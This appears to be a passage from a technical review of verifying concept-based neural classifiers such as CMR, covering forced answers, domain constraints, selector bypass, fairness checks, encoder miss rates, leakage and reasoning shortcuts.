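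|---|---|---|---|
| *bald* → ¬*wavy hair* | 2,048 | 1 | 0 |
| *bald* → ¬*male* | 2,048 | 1 | 0 |
| *blond* → ¬*black hair* | 2,048 | 17 | 16 |

The second row states as a theorem the absurd behaviour that a reader can spot in the rules by eye. Its proof uses the same assumption as the proof of the sensible property about wavy hair. Whenever the encoder correctly recognises a bald man and respects the constraint, the model's answer to "male" is guaranteed to be wrong. A search for forced answers can therefore also find guaranteed mistakes, which may be its best use on a rule memory like this one.

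The property in the third row fails, although most people would expect it of any model of hair colour. One rule for "black hair" requires seven concepts to be absent, but "blond" is not one of them. The rule is true for a blond person with none of the other eleven features, so the selector could pick it and the model would answer "black hair". The share of combinations that are counterexamples, 17 of 2,048, does not indicate how often they occur. A blond person with no other listed feature is quite ordinary, whereas the single counterexample in the first row describes a person who could hardly exist. Making "blond" negative in that one rule would remove all 16 counterexamples that remain under the constraint.

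The same caution applies to the number of forced answers. For "wavy hair", the printed rules force a no on 3,911 of the 4,096 combinations (95%) and never force a yes. But a face with none of the twelve features is one of the 185 open combinations, because the second and third rules are true for it and the first is not.

### Choosing a domain constraint

Adding constraints can make a desired property provable, but each one limits the proof to inputs for which the encoder's predictions satisfy it. CMR's encoder predicts "bald" and "blond" separately, so nothing in the design guarantees that its predictions will satisfy a constraint against predicting both.

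An overly strong constraint can also make a proof vacuous. Under ¬(*bald* ∧ *blond*), a developer can prove that bald, blond people have wavy hair and also that they do not, because no permitted combination includes both *bald* and *blond*. Before relying on a proof, the developer should therefore use one extra solver query to confirm that φ and $D$ can be true together.

Constraints can also help prove the other kind of property. Suppose a memory holds the rules *red* and ¬*blue*. "Red implies yes" fails without a constraint, because an object could be both colours and the selector could pick the second rule. If the developer assumes that no object is both red and blue, "red" entails both rules and the property holds.

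For the wavy hair property, editing the memory would be cleaner than adding an assumption. If a developer changes "bald" from positive to negative in the first rule, the rule requires eleven features and no baldness. It is still false for practically every face, so the selector can still use it to answer no. All three rules are then false whenever "bald" is true, so the property follows from the rules alone.

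The proof also doesn't transfer to another memory trained on the same task. Debot and colleagues print part of the memory of a model with 37 face concepts. One of its rules for "wavy hair" requires bangs, brown hair, a goatee and heavy makeup, among other things, but includes neither "bald" nor "blond". The constraint on bald and blond people therefore doesn't exclude this rule, and *bald* → ¬*wavy hair* is no longer provable. A further constraint, such as "nobody is both bald and brown-haired", would exclude it. But each new memory may need its own set of assumptions, and someone has to judge whether they are true.

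The printed list is incomplete, but it is enough to refute the property, because one rule compatible with baldness is a counterexample regardless of the other rules. An incomplete list cannot prove such a property, since a missing rule might be an exception. In the bird memory, the printed rule for Brewer's blackbird requires black wings but makes "white wings" irrelevant. So *white wings* → ¬*Brewer's blackbird* also fails, whatever the unprinted rules for this species are, unless the developer assumes that black and white wings exclude each other, which would be false for birds with patterned wings.

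### From the formula to the running model

The global formula assumes that the selector picks exactly one rule, while the running model averages all of them. With hard concepts, this difference does not affect forced answers, because the score for yes is the total probability that the selector gives to the true rules. The score is exactly 0 if all the rules are false and exactly 1 if all are true, so the answer is the same for any choice of weights and any decision threshold between 0 and 1.

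A property that mentions which rule is selected can be proved from the formula and still fail in the running model. In the formula, the answer is no whenever the selected rule is false, but the running model can answer yes even when its most probable rule is false, if true rules together outweigh it. Developers should therefore state properties only in terms of concepts and answers.

With soft concepts, the rules receive probabilities, so a property such as *blue* → ¬*apple* needs an interpretation before anyone can check it. The natural one is to count "blue" as true if its probability is above 50%, and the answer as yes if its score is above 50%. The two kinds of forced answer then behave differently.

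A proof of "φ implies no" still holds when the rules are evaluated on concept probabilities instead of thresholded concepts. If an input's thresholded concepts make every rule false, each rule has at least one unmet condition. If that condition requires a concept to be present, the probability that it is present is at most 0.5. If it requires a concept to be absent, the probability that it is absent is below 0.5. The rule's value is the product of such probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so it is at most 0.5. The average of the rules' values is then also at most 0.5, and the answer is no.

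This argument holds only if the answer threshold is at least 50%. For a rare disease, a developer might lower it to 30% to miss fewer cases. A rule with the single condition *bone spur* would then return yes at a probability of 0.45, even though "bone spur" counts as absent. With hard concepts, the lower threshold would not cause this problem.

A proof from the rules that φ implies yes may not hold for the running model. Suppose a memory holds only the rule $c_1 \land c_2$, and the encoder gives each concept a probability of 0.6. Both concepts count as present, so the formula entails a yes, but the model computes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and answers no. If the concepts are independent, both are present only 36% of the time, so answering no is the better bet rather than a programming error.

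In the two-rule example with *red* and *red* ∧ ¬*square*, the answer was yes regardless of the selector when the concepts were hard, but it depends on the selector when they are soft. If "red" has a probability of 0.6 and "square" has a probability of 0.4, the first rule has a value of 0.6 and the second has 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The score is then above 50% only if the selector gives the first rule more than about 58% of the probability.

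A developer can make such a proof hold by requiring higher confidence in each condition. If the longest rule has $k$ conditions and the encoder gives each condition a probability above $0.5^{1/k}$, every rule has a value above 0.5 and the yes prediction is guaranteed again. The required confidence is about 71% for two conditions, 94% for twelve and 99.4% for 112. Evaluating each rule by its least certain condition, as the Deep Concept Reasoner does, would avoid the problem, because the minimum of several numbers above 0.5 is also above 0.5. However, the values would then no longer be the probabilities that CMR's design assumes.

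Debot and colleagues used hard concepts throughout, so both kinds of proof apply to the models in their experiments. Both also apply at every step of H-CMR, which thresholds the predicted concepts at 50% before using them in further rules. Switching either model to soft concepts to gain accuracy preserves the guarantees that certain cases never get a positive prediction, provided the answer threshold stays at 50% or higher, but loses the guarantees that certain cases always get one.

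## How much does the neural rule selector limit what can be proved?

A proof from the rules holds whichever rule the selector picks, but it exists only where all the rules agree, and nothing in CMR's design ensures that they agree anywhere. The memory that Debot and colleagues use to prove a theorem about how accurate CMR can be is also the worst case for verification.

### A memory that allows every answer

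The theorem states that CMR is a universal binary classifier. This means that it can match any division of the inputs into yes and no about as well as an unrestricted neural network can, whatever its concepts are. The proof uses a memory with three rules:

$$R_1 = \text{always yes}, \qquad R_2 = c_1 \land \dots \land c_{n_C}, \qquad R_3 = \neg c_1 \land \dots \land \neg c_{n_C}.$$

Suppose the model should output $h(x)$ for the input $x$. If $h(x)$ is yes, the selector picks $R_1$, which is true for every input. If $h(x)$ is no and at least one concept is off, it picks $R_2$, which is false because it requires every concept to be on. If $h(x)$ is no and every concept is on, it picks $R_3$, which is false because it requires every concept to be off. The model therefore outputs $h(x)$ in every case. The selector is a neural network that receives the image, so a large enough selector can learn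 $h$ as well as any other network could. It can also learn when the encoder switches every concept on.

This argument doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. A model whose only concept is "square" could recognise apples perfectly.

The theorem is stated for more than three rules, but its proof uses exactly three, so Debot and colleagues presumably meant "at least three". Two rules are enough. If the memory holds the rules *square* and ¬*square*, one is true and the other false for every input, so the selector can produce either answer by choosing between them. A single rule is not enough, because it fixes the answer for each combination of concept values.

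The theorem's memory is useless for verification. A memory entails an answer only when every rule agrees on it, and these rules never all agree. $R_1$ is always true, so they never all give no. $R_2$ and $R_3$ can't both be true, so they never all give yes. A developer can therefore prove only empty statements, such as "the answer is yes or no".

The same reasoning gives a quick test for any memory. If a memory contains an empty rule and two rules that clash, with some concept positive in one and negative in the other, the rules imply nothing about the answer. This can also happen without an empty rule, as with the rules *square* and ¬*square*.

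### Two published memories that force no answer

Training sometimes produces such memories. In one experiment on the celebrity faces, Debot and colleagues left the model only one concept, "five o'clock shadow". For "male", it learned these three rules:

1. Always yes.
2. There is a five o'clock shadow.
3. There is no five o'clock shadow.

This is the memory from the proof, with one concept. The model learned the same three rules for "black hair" and "wavy hair". Since the three memories are identical, any difference between the model's answers to the three questions comes from the selector. Debot and colleagues acknowledge that these rules are not meaningful but consider the result reasonable for a model with a single concept.

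The restaurant reviews are a more serious case because they have twelve concepts, which record whether the food, ambience, service and noise are good, bad or unmentioned. The printed memory for "negative" contains an empty rule, a rule that requires "food unmentioned" to be false and another that requires it to be true. The memory for "positive" contains the same three kinds of rule. For any review, the empty rule holds and at least one of the other two fails, so neither memory forces an answer. A developer therefore cannot prove even that the model never labels a review positive when the review reports bad food, service and ambience.

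Adding a domain constraint repaired the proof for the property *bald* → ¬*wavy hair*, but no constraint can repair this one unless it rules out every case to which the property applies. An empty rule stays true under any assumption about the concepts, so the answer can't become a forced no. Rules that clash can't all be true at once, so the answer can't become a forced yes either.

According to Debot and colleagues, the empty rule for "negative" means that the other rules cannot produce a yes for some of the negative reviews in the training data. The empty rule covers those reviews, but it also makes every proof impossible.

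### Accuracy when concepts are missing

Debot and colleagues trained CMR on the faces with 37, 12 and 1 concepts. Its accuracy stayed high, while the accuracy of every competitor with a bottleneck fell sharply. Among the competitors, only the concept embedding model, which also passes extra information around its concept values, avoided the fall. Debot and colleagues present CMR's stable result as an advantage, which it is for accuracy, but with one concept the rules contribute nothing to the decision. The neural network makes the decision itself by selecting either a true rule or a false one.

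De Santis and colleagues, whose mixtures make up for missing concepts in the same way, list the selector as a limitation because it "operates as a black-box".

There is a direct trade-off between this robustness and the number of guarantees. Suppose the memory forces the answer $a(c)$ whenever the encoder predicts the combination $c$. The model is then wrong on every input with those concept values whose correct answer is different. The forced answers together contribute

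$$\sum_{c \text{ forced}} P(c)\; P\big(y \neq a(c) \mid c\big)$$

to the error rate, where $P(c)$ is the share of inputs with the combination $c$ and $y$ is the correct answer. If the concepts contain everything the task needs, this sum can be zero. If they don't, some guarantees cost accuracy. In the digit task without concepts for 0 and 1, the pairs (3,0) and (3,1) look the same to the rules and are about equally common. Any forced answer to "is the sum 4?" would be wrong for half of these pairs. CMR gets them right because its memory leaves the answer open.

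So CMR's high accuracy with few concepts and its lack of provable properties have the same cause. A developer who sees that CMR is accurate with a poor set of concepts should expect to prove little about it.

### Properties that hold but cannot be proved

The method can also be too cautious. It allows for every selection, including ones that the trained selector never makes.

For the coloured digits, the memory for "even" holds the five correct rules, one for each even digit, and the model is about 99% accurate. But *2* → *even* does not follow from the memory. If the encoder predicts a 2 and the selector picks the rule for 0, that rule is false and the model predicts "not even". The trained selector almost certainly makes this mistake very rarely, if at all, but confirming this would require analysing the selector's weights. The memory does entail that the model never classifies a predicted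 3 as even, because a 3 makes all five rules false.

Like most good memories, this one gives only guarantees of the form "never answer yes when …". That may be enough for a safety requirement such as "never approve this treatment for a patient with that allergy". But if the dangerous mistake is a missed diagnosis, the developer needs a guarantee of the form "always answer yes when …", which a memory with several distinct rules rarely provides.

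Sometimes the only obstacle to proving a property is a slot that the selector hardly uses. The developer can delete this slot instead of proving that the selector avoids it, then rescale the remaining selection probabilities to sum to 1 and measure the accuracy again. The proof then applies to the smaller memory, and the accuracy will be about the same if the slot was hardly used.

A developer can also add the requirement as an override, for example by making the program answer yes to "even" whenever the encoder predicts a 2. This works for guarantees of both kinds, and it doesn't lower accuracy on the test data if the model already behaved that way. But the same override would work for a bottleneck model whose last step is an unreadable network. CMR's advantage is therefore greatest for requirements that nobody thought of in advance, which a person might notice by reading the rules.

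### An irrelevant concept can still affect the answer

Debot and colleagues suggest that people could edit the roles in a memory to remove biases and "ensure counterfactual fairness". Counterfactual fairness requires, roughly, that the decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to a different group. The proposed edit makes a concept irrelevant by ruling out its positive and negative roles. (They describe setting the two logits to 0. A logit is the raw score that the decoder turns into a probability, and a score of 0 doesn't exclude a role, so the edit has to set the probabilities themselves to 0.)

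The edit guarantees less than it seems to. Suppose a company uses CMR to decide which applicants to invite to an interview, and each application includes a photograph. The concepts are "experienced", "degree" and "female", and the developer has made "female" irrelevant everywhere. The memory holds two rules:

- *experienced*
- *experienced* ∧ *degree*

Both rules look fair, but the selector receives the whole application, including the photograph, and it might pick the first rule for men and the second for women. An experienced man without a degree would then get an invitation, while a woman with the same record would not. Nobody can find this bias by reading the memory, because it is entirely in the choice of rule.

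Correcting concepts by hand would not reveal it either. If an auditor takes the woman's application and switches "female" off, neither rule changes, and the selector still receives the same photograph. The answer is still no, so sex appears to have no effect on the decision.

To check independence formally, a developer can write two copies of the global formula, one for each applicant, with the same values for every concept except "female", and check whether the two answers must be equal. If each copy has its own selection variables, the answers must be equal only where they are forced. Applicants without experience get a forced no, and those with both experience and a degree get a forced yes, but the answer is not forced for experienced applicants without a degree. If the developer assumes that both applicants get the same rule, the answers are always equal, but this assumption rules out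 the bias that the check is meant to detect.

Role editing therefore ensures fairness only for forced answers, and only in the sense that changing this one concept does not affect the answer. No published experiment tests this. "Male" is one of the answers in the face task, so no printed memory has a person's sex as a concept. The closest case is the coloured digits, where colour is irrelevant in every rule, but the colours were random, so the selector had nothing to learn from them. If most even digits in the training data had been red, the selector could have learned to use colour for digits that are hard to read, and the rules might have looked the same.

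### Do prototype rules solve the problem?

Debot and colleagues acknowledge the risk, writing that if CMR learned the three rules from their proof, the selector would become "a proxy for *y*". They respond that the selector is as interpretable as the rules it chooses from, and that the regularisation in CMR's training makes those rules resemble real examples. If the selector picks a rule that describes a sooty albatross, a person can understand why the model answered yes.

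This reply is partly convincing, because the regularisation penalises empty rules and the penalty grows with the number of concepts. On the digit tasks, the learned memories contain the correct rules and no empty ones.

But Debot and colleagues also used the regularisation for the reviews, where both memories still contain an empty rule despite the twelve concepts. A penalty makes such rules less likely but doesn't exclude them. It also doesn't make the choice of rule informative when the answer is no.

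The stronger part of the reply is that anyone can inspect the memory and see how much its rules allow them to prove. A developer who finds an empty rule alongside two conflicting ones knows before deployment that the memory guarantees nothing, and can reject or retrain the model. The developer couldn't learn this by inspecting an unreadable task predictor.

### Restricting the selector

A developer can reduce the selector's freedom by giving it only the encoder's concept predictions, as Debot and colleagues did for the digit sums with the full set of concepts. If the predictions are hard, the answer becomes a fixed function of the concepts. In the interview example, the selector can then no longer react to the photograph. If the developer also withholds "female" from the selector, changing that concept alone could no longer affect the answer. Counterfactual fairness would still require more,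 since other concepts, such as "career break", can depend on a person's sex.

Restricting the selector to the concepts loses the accuracy that it recovered from the image. For example, without the concepts for 0 and 1, CMR could no longer distinguish (3,0) from (3,1). *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* does not apply this restriction in H-CMR, whose selectors also use the image.

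The restriction doesn't let the developer prove more from the rules, either. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* points out that a network still comes between the concepts and the answer. If five concepts are all present, the answer is yes whether the network chooses a rule that requires all five, a rule that requires two of them or an empty rule, and a person can't tell why it chose the one it did. If it chooses the empty rule, the network has in effect made the decision alone. To prove more than the forced answers, the developer has to examine the selector, either by running it on every combination of a few hard concepts or by using a verifier for neural networks.

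The opposite restriction would remove from the selector's input everything the concepts already express. The same paper argues that, when the concept set is complete, this would ruin CMR by making the choice of rule random. For the digits 1 and 2, the selector would choose at random among the four rules for "the sum is 3", only one of which applies.

De Santis and colleagues also restrict the selector, though they don't present it that way. In their mixtures, one choice of formula determines all the answers at once, whereas CMR chooses a rule for each answer separately. With two linear experts and 200 bird species, each combination of concept values allows at most two species, whatever the selector does. They argue that a finite list of formulas limits how much of the input can bypass the concepts, and this is clearly true for a task with many classes. A finite list doesn't help with a single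 yes/no question, because two formulas are enough to allow both answers.

### Removing the selector

A more radical option is to drop the selector and apply all the rules at once, so that the model answers yes if at least one is true:

$$y \Leftrightarrow R_1 \lor \dots \lor R_{n_R}.$$

The sidechannel paper calls this "bottleneck mode". Each combination of concepts then has exactly one answer, and a developer can prove or refute any property of the concepts and the answer. Everything provable from the original memory remains true in this mode, because the forced answers are the same.

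A memory trained with a selector often fails without one. For example, the published review rules include empty rules, which without a selector would make the model call every review both positive and negative. The paper therefore adds a training penalty for differences between the model's predictions with and without the selector. It also proposes the Sidechannel Independence Score, the share of inputs on which the two predictions agree. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, some of them even on the digit sums, where the concepts are sufficient.

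With the penalty, CMR on the digit sums could be accurate or independent of its selector, but not both. The cause seems to have been its rule learning. When the team added rules from a decision tree and let CMR learn three more, it came close to perfect on both measures. It is unclear whether the original CMR depends as heavily on its selector, because the team had switched off the regularisation that makes rules resemble examples. On the faces, where the concepts are incomplete, independence reduces accuracy somewhat, and the developer has to choose how much to give up. The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly for a simpler model with a linear last step, whose best version scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The paper leaves the penalty's effect on the quality of learned rules to future work.

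A high score is also weaker than a proof because it describes only how often the selector matters on typical inputs. The paper understates the score's uncertainty. For 60% agreement on 1,000 test inputs, it gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the formula it cites gives about 56% to 64%.

### Banning empty rules and counting forced answers

A ban on empty rules would be easy to enforce, but a memory with the rules *square* and ¬*square* would satisfy it and still force nothing. The reviews also show what can happen when someone deletes an empty rule from a finished memory. Each of the four topics can be good, bad or unmentioned, which gives 81 realistic combinations. The table counts the forced answers for the printed review rules and for two digit memories, and none of these memories forces a yes.

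| Memory | Realistic combinations | Forced no | Left to the selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Even", coloured digits | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| "The sum is 3" | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| "Negative" review, as printed | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| "Negative" review, empty rule deleted | 81 | 67 | 14 |
| "Positive" review, as printed | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| "Positive" review, empty rule deleted | 81 | 61 | 20 |

The deletion creates many guarantees, but most are bad. Apart from rules that no real review can meet, every remaining rule in both memories requires that the review not mention noise. The model would therefore never call a review that mentions noise positive or negative. It would also never call a review with good service negative, however bad the food was. Retraining with the ban in place might produce better rules, but they would have to cover every case the empty rule had covered, which would probably require a larger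 memory or reduce accuracy.

Developers could at least report the share of forced answers next to the accuracy, which none of the published experiments does. This share depends heavily on which combinations are counted. The memory for "even" forces 99.5% of the answers over all 4,096 combinations of the ten digits and two colours, but half over the 20 that can really occur. In the face memory for "male" with twelve concepts, about 75% of all combinations have a forced answer. However, the answer is open for everyone who is neither bald nor blond, which is most people. Nearly all the forced answers are "not male" for someone who is bald or blond.

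A more informative figure would be the share of test inputs whose predicted concepts lead to a forced answer. Computing it requires one pass over the test set and no access to the selector's weights. It can't exceed the Sidechannel Independence Score on the same data, because removing the selector doesn't change a forced answer. The developer should also count how many of the forced answers are correct.

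## What does a proof about predicted concepts say about the world?

The properties proved so far all concern the encoder's output. If nobody counts as both bald and blond, the rules for the celebrity faces guarantee that the model never predicts "wavy hair" when it also predicts "bald". This guarantee does not cover a bald man whom the encoder marks as not bald, because two of the three rules for "wavy hair" may then be true, and the selector may pick one of them.

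### How large can the gap be?

Let $c$ be the predicted concept values and $c^*$ the true ones. Suppose a developer has proved that the model answers no whenever $c$ satisfies φ, a conjunction of $k$ conditions $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_k$ such as *bald* ∧ ¬*goatee*. How often can $c^*$ satisfy φ while the model answers yes?

The proof excludes a yes whenever φ is true of the predicted values. A violation therefore requires the encoder to get at least one of the $k$ conditions wrong. Adding up the separate chances of each mistake counts some inputs twice but leaves none out, so

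$$P\big(\varphi(c^*) \land y\big) \;\le\; P\big(\varphi(c^*) \land \neg\varphi(c)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i, \qquad m_i = P\big(\ell_i(c^*) \land \neg \ell_i(c)\big).$$

The miss rate $m_i$ is the share of all inputs that meet condition $i$ but for which the encoder predicts the opposite. For *bald*, these are the bald people whom the encoder classifies as not bald, and for ¬*goatee*, they are the people without a goatee whom it classifies as having one. The bound holds whether or not the mistakes are independent.

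Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 faces (2%) are bald and the encoder misses 100 of them. If it makes no other mistakes with this concept, its accuracy on "bald" is 99%. At most 1% of all faces can violate the property, but the proof doesn't cover half of the bald ones. A developer who cares about bald people has to divide the overall error rate by the share of faces that are bald, which gives 1% / 2% = 50%.

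The sum is also of little use when φ describes a rare combination. If two conditions have miss rates of 1% and 3%, the bound is 4%, but if only 0.2% of faces meet both conditions, violations can't exceed 0.2% anyway. In that case it is better to collect labelled examples for which φ is true and count how many the encoder recognises. This takes a lot of data. A test set of 1,000 faces would contain about 20 bald ones, and if the encoder missed 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate on bald faces would run from about 27% to 73%.

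The developer can lower the miss rate without changing the proof. With hard concepts, the proof holds for any threshold, so the encoder could output "allergy" at a probability of 10% instead of 50%. It would miss fewer allergies but raise more false alarms, each of which would make the model output "no" for a patient who could have had the drug. CMR's training uses a threshold of 50%, so the developer would need to measure its accuracy again.

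### What the published concept accuracies show

Debot and colleagues report that CMR predicts 99.74% of the concepts correctly for the digit sums, 92.70% for the restaurant reviews, 86.80% for the faces and 85.95% for the birds. Its competitors have similar figures. These averages over concepts make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

For the digit sums, an encoder that never recognised any digit would still be right about 18 of the 20 concepts, or 90%. At 99.74% concept accuracy, the encoder gets 20 × 0.26 = 5.2 concepts wrong per 100 pairs of images. A misread digit usually makes two concepts wrong, the one for the true digit and the one for the predicted digit, so the encoder misreads about 2.6 digits per 100 pairs. This is close to the 2.75% of sums that CMR gets wrong. Each pair has two digits, so about 1.3% of digits are misread, and a proof about "the first digit is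 3" covers nearly 99% of real 3s if 3s are about as hard to read as other digits.

Concept accuracy is much lower on the other datasets. An accuracy of 86.80% means about five wrong concepts per face if the figure covers all 37 face concepts, and 85.95% means almost 16 wrong concepts per bird. Some bird concepts are true in only about 0.5% of the photographs, so an encoder could miss every instance of one and still be 99.5% accurate on it. Because the paper gives no figures for individual concepts, readers can't use it to calculate how many bald people the proof about wavy hair covers.

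### When predictions break a domain constraint

The wavy hair proof also assumes that the encoder never predicts "bald" and "blond" together. If a proof relies on a constraint $D$, its violations add to the bound:

$$P\big(\varphi(c^*) \land y\big) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i + P\big(\neg D(c)\big).$$

CMR's encoder applies a threshold to each concept separately. For a man with a shaved head in bright light, it might give 0.55 for "bald" and 0.6 for "blond", and both then count as true. At least one of these probabilities must be wrong, because the correct probabilities of mutually exclusive concepts can't add up to more than 1.

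Other constraints can fail even when every probability is correct. In a restaurant review, the food is either good, bad or unmentioned. If an ambiguous review has probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 for these, none exceeds 0.5, so the model predicts that all three are false. A proof that assumes one of them is true doesn't cover this review.

Measuring $P(\neg D(c))$ is easy because it requires only predictions, not labels. The developer can also enforce the constraint, for example by keeping only the more probable of "bald" and "blond" when both pass the threshold. The proof then holds for every input, but this filtering will sometimes discard the correct concept, which raises that concept's miss rate.

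For the printed face memory, the encoder would have to predict all twelve concepts at once to break the property. The danger of that is tiny, and the concepts the encoder misses matter far more.

### Leakage

The miss rate compares a predicted concept with its label, but two encoders with the same miss rates can pass on very different information. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the model's concepts represents this. During training, the model may learn to slightly adjust its value for "tumour grade" based on signs of spread. A doctor who corrects the grade would then erase the information about spread.

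To measure this, Parisini and colleagues compare how informative a predicted concept is about the answer with how informative it should be. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept $i$ is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(c_i; y)}{H(y)} - \frac{I(c_i^*; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, the entropy $H(y)$ measures the uncertainty about it, and the mutual information $I(c_i; y)$ is the amount by which knowing $c_i$ reduces that uncertainty. If the true tumour grade removes 30% of the uncertainty about the treatment and the predicted grade removes 50%, the score is 0.2. A second score, for interconcept leakage, makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

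A model can predict every concept correctly and still have leakage. On images of simple three-dimensional shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck models with soft concepts, one with weak concept supervision and one with even weaker supervision. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, the first model lost no accuracy and the second lost about 67 percentage points. The second model had evidently based its answers on the exact concept probabilities. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the CTL score and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is a useful but rough warning.

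Leakage was usually higher when the concept set was incomplete (14 of 15 comparisons) or when the last step was too simple for the task (7 of 9). Both scores were close to zero for models with hard concepts, but Parisini and colleagues use "hard" only for models that also train the encoder and the task predictor independently, which CMR does not fully do.

Thresholding a concept removes the information in the difference between 0.8 and 0.9, but the resulting yes or no can still be misleading. Suppose the concepts are "red", "round" and "square", which can't separate apples from tomatoes. If the encoder wrongly predicted "square" for every tomato, the rule *red* ∧ *round* ∧ ¬*square* would separate them perfectly. The proof of *square* → ¬*apple* would still be valid, but in practice the property would exclude tomatoes.

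CMR probably has little of this kind of leakage, though this is a guess from its design, since Debot and colleagues report no leakage scores. Every square tomato is a mistake according to the concept labels, and the threshold has no useful gradient through which training on the answer labels could lead the encoder to make that mistake. Encoding extra information in the concepts would also help CMR less, because the selector is a second route from the image to the answer. Training on the answers can still affect the layers that the encoder shares with the selector.

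### Reasoning shortcuts

Training can also give a concept a different meaning while every answer stays correct. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) mentions self-driving systems that confuse pedestrians with red lights. The car has to stop for both, so the training answers don't reveal the confusion. A developer could prove that the car always stops when the model predicts "pedestrian", even though that prediction might mean a red light.

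Earlier work studied models whose rules are correct and fixed. Bortolotti and colleagues extend this work to models that also learn their rules, where errors in the concepts and the rules can cancel out. In their main example, the input is two handwritten digits and the task is to predict whether their sum is odd. The training data have no concept labels and include pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one, but never an even digit followed by an odd one.

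A model can answer all the training examples correctly by learning only whether each digit is odd and subtracting the second value from the first. As a CMR rule, this is *sum odd* ⇔ $c_1$ ∧ ¬$c_2$.

| Digits | In training data? | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Sum odd? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | yes | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 3 and 5 | yes | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| 7 and 2 | yes | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
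| 2 and 7 | no | 0 | 1 | yes | **no** |

The short rule entails ¬$c_1$ → ¬*sum odd*. The proof of this entailment is correct for the model, but the entailment guarantees a wrong answer for every pair of the missing kind.

Bortolotti and colleagues define a model as having the intended semantics if each learned concept corresponds to exactly one true concept, up to reordering and reversible relabelling, and the learned rules undo these changes before applying the correct rule. For example, a model that swaps "yes" and "no" for one concept still qualifies if its rules swap them back. A joint reasoning shortcut is any solution that fits the training answers as well as possible without having the intended semantics.

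If the input determines the true concepts and the true concepts determine the answer, the number of deterministic shortcuts is the number of pairs of encoder and rules that answer every training combination correctly but don't have the intended semantics.

Even a tiny task can have many shortcuts. Suppose each digit is 0 or 1, the training data includes all four pairs, and the task is again to say whether the sum is odd. An encoder that processes both images together can map the four true pairs to the four predicted pairs in 4⁴ = 256 ways, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign an answer to each predicted pair. Of the 4,096 combinations, 168 answer every example correctly. Only 8 of these have the intended semantics, counting versions in which the two concepts swap places or either concept's values are swapped. The other 160 are shortcuts. Fixing the correct rule in advance still leaves 16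 encoders that get every answer right.

If the encoder uses one network to read the first digit and another to read the second, all 160 shortcuts disappear, because a network that ignored its digit would make some answers wrong. With ten possible digits, separate networks don't remove every shortcut, since each can still reduce its digit to odd or even.

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the number of deterministic shortcuts determines whether any shortcuts exist, including those with uncertain concepts or rules. If that number is zero, a model that fits the training data perfectly must have the intended semantics. In their experiments on several tasks, models often failed to meet the conditions, even with several natural mitigations combined. The learned rules tended to be much simpler than the correct ones, so a short, readable rule may not mean that the model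 has understood the task.

CMR is much less prone to shortcuts because Debot and colleagues train it with a label for every concept in every example. In the task with the digits 0 and 1, complete labels for all four pairs leave only the correct encoder and the correct set of answers. Full labels therefore rule out every shortcut on the training data, provided the encoder reproduces the labels.

Concept labels constrain the encoder only on combinations that appear in training. If the pair (0,1) never occurs there, the encoder can map it to any of the four predicted pairs, and the rules can give either answer for a predicted (0,1). This leaves 8 solutions that fit all the concept labels and answers, and only one has both the right encoder and the right rules. A person who reads the rules can spot a wrong answer for a rare combination, but can't tell from them how the encoder will treat a combination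 it has never seen. On the bird data, the encoder gets almost 16 concepts wrong per photograph, so it doesn't reproduce the labels reliably even on familiar kinds of image.

### Is the encoder looking at the right thing?

An encoder can match every label in a test set while using the wrong evidence. If fruit in the photographs is red whenever it lies in a bowl, the encoder can recognise bowls and report "red fruit". *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tests whether encoders rely on the part of an image that shows the concept. It defines a concept's local region as a smallest set of input features, such as pixels, that fully predicts the concept. Changes outside this region should not affect the prediction.

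Raman and colleagues use three measures. The first is the largest change in a concept's prediction found by searching over changes to the image outside that concept's region. The second is the largest difference between predictions for images with the same true value for the concept. The third is how far the prediction moves when the region of an unrelated concept is covered with a constant colour.

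They found that many models in common use fail these tests, even when the training data contain no misleading correlations, because the encoders can't always distinguish between concepts. The masking test seems the most relevant to ordinary use. The search for the worst change can produce images that no camera would take. The comparison between images doesn't isolate the region, since a single misread image gives a high value whatever caused the error.

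In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) ran a simpler test by masking the background of the photographs. The table gives the results for an ordinary bottleneck model as percentages.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy, whole image | Concept accuracy, background masked | Task accuracy, whole image | Task accuracy, background masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 90.8 | 85.3 | 65.3 | 36.0 |
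| Animals | 93.3 | 90.2 | 75.4 | 45.2 |
| Faces | 91.1 | 87.5 | 51.2 | 30.0 |

The share of wrong bird concepts rises from 9.2% to 14.7%, and the model loses nearly half of its correct answers. Some of this decline may occur because a photograph with a blank background looks unlike anything in the training data. Each figure comes from a single training run.

In one example that is harder to explain away, Huang and colleagues masked the parts of a hummingbird that showed certain concepts, and the model's scores for several of those concepts went up. Two of the four concept predictions they show became wrong, but the model still named the species correctly.

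Huang and colleagues also trained a model that encourages the internal features supporting a concept to form a coherent group. It was slightly less sensitive to masking, which reduced its bird concept accuracy from 90.6% to 85.7%. They acknowledge that their coherence scores don't guarantee that a concept depends on the intended evidence.

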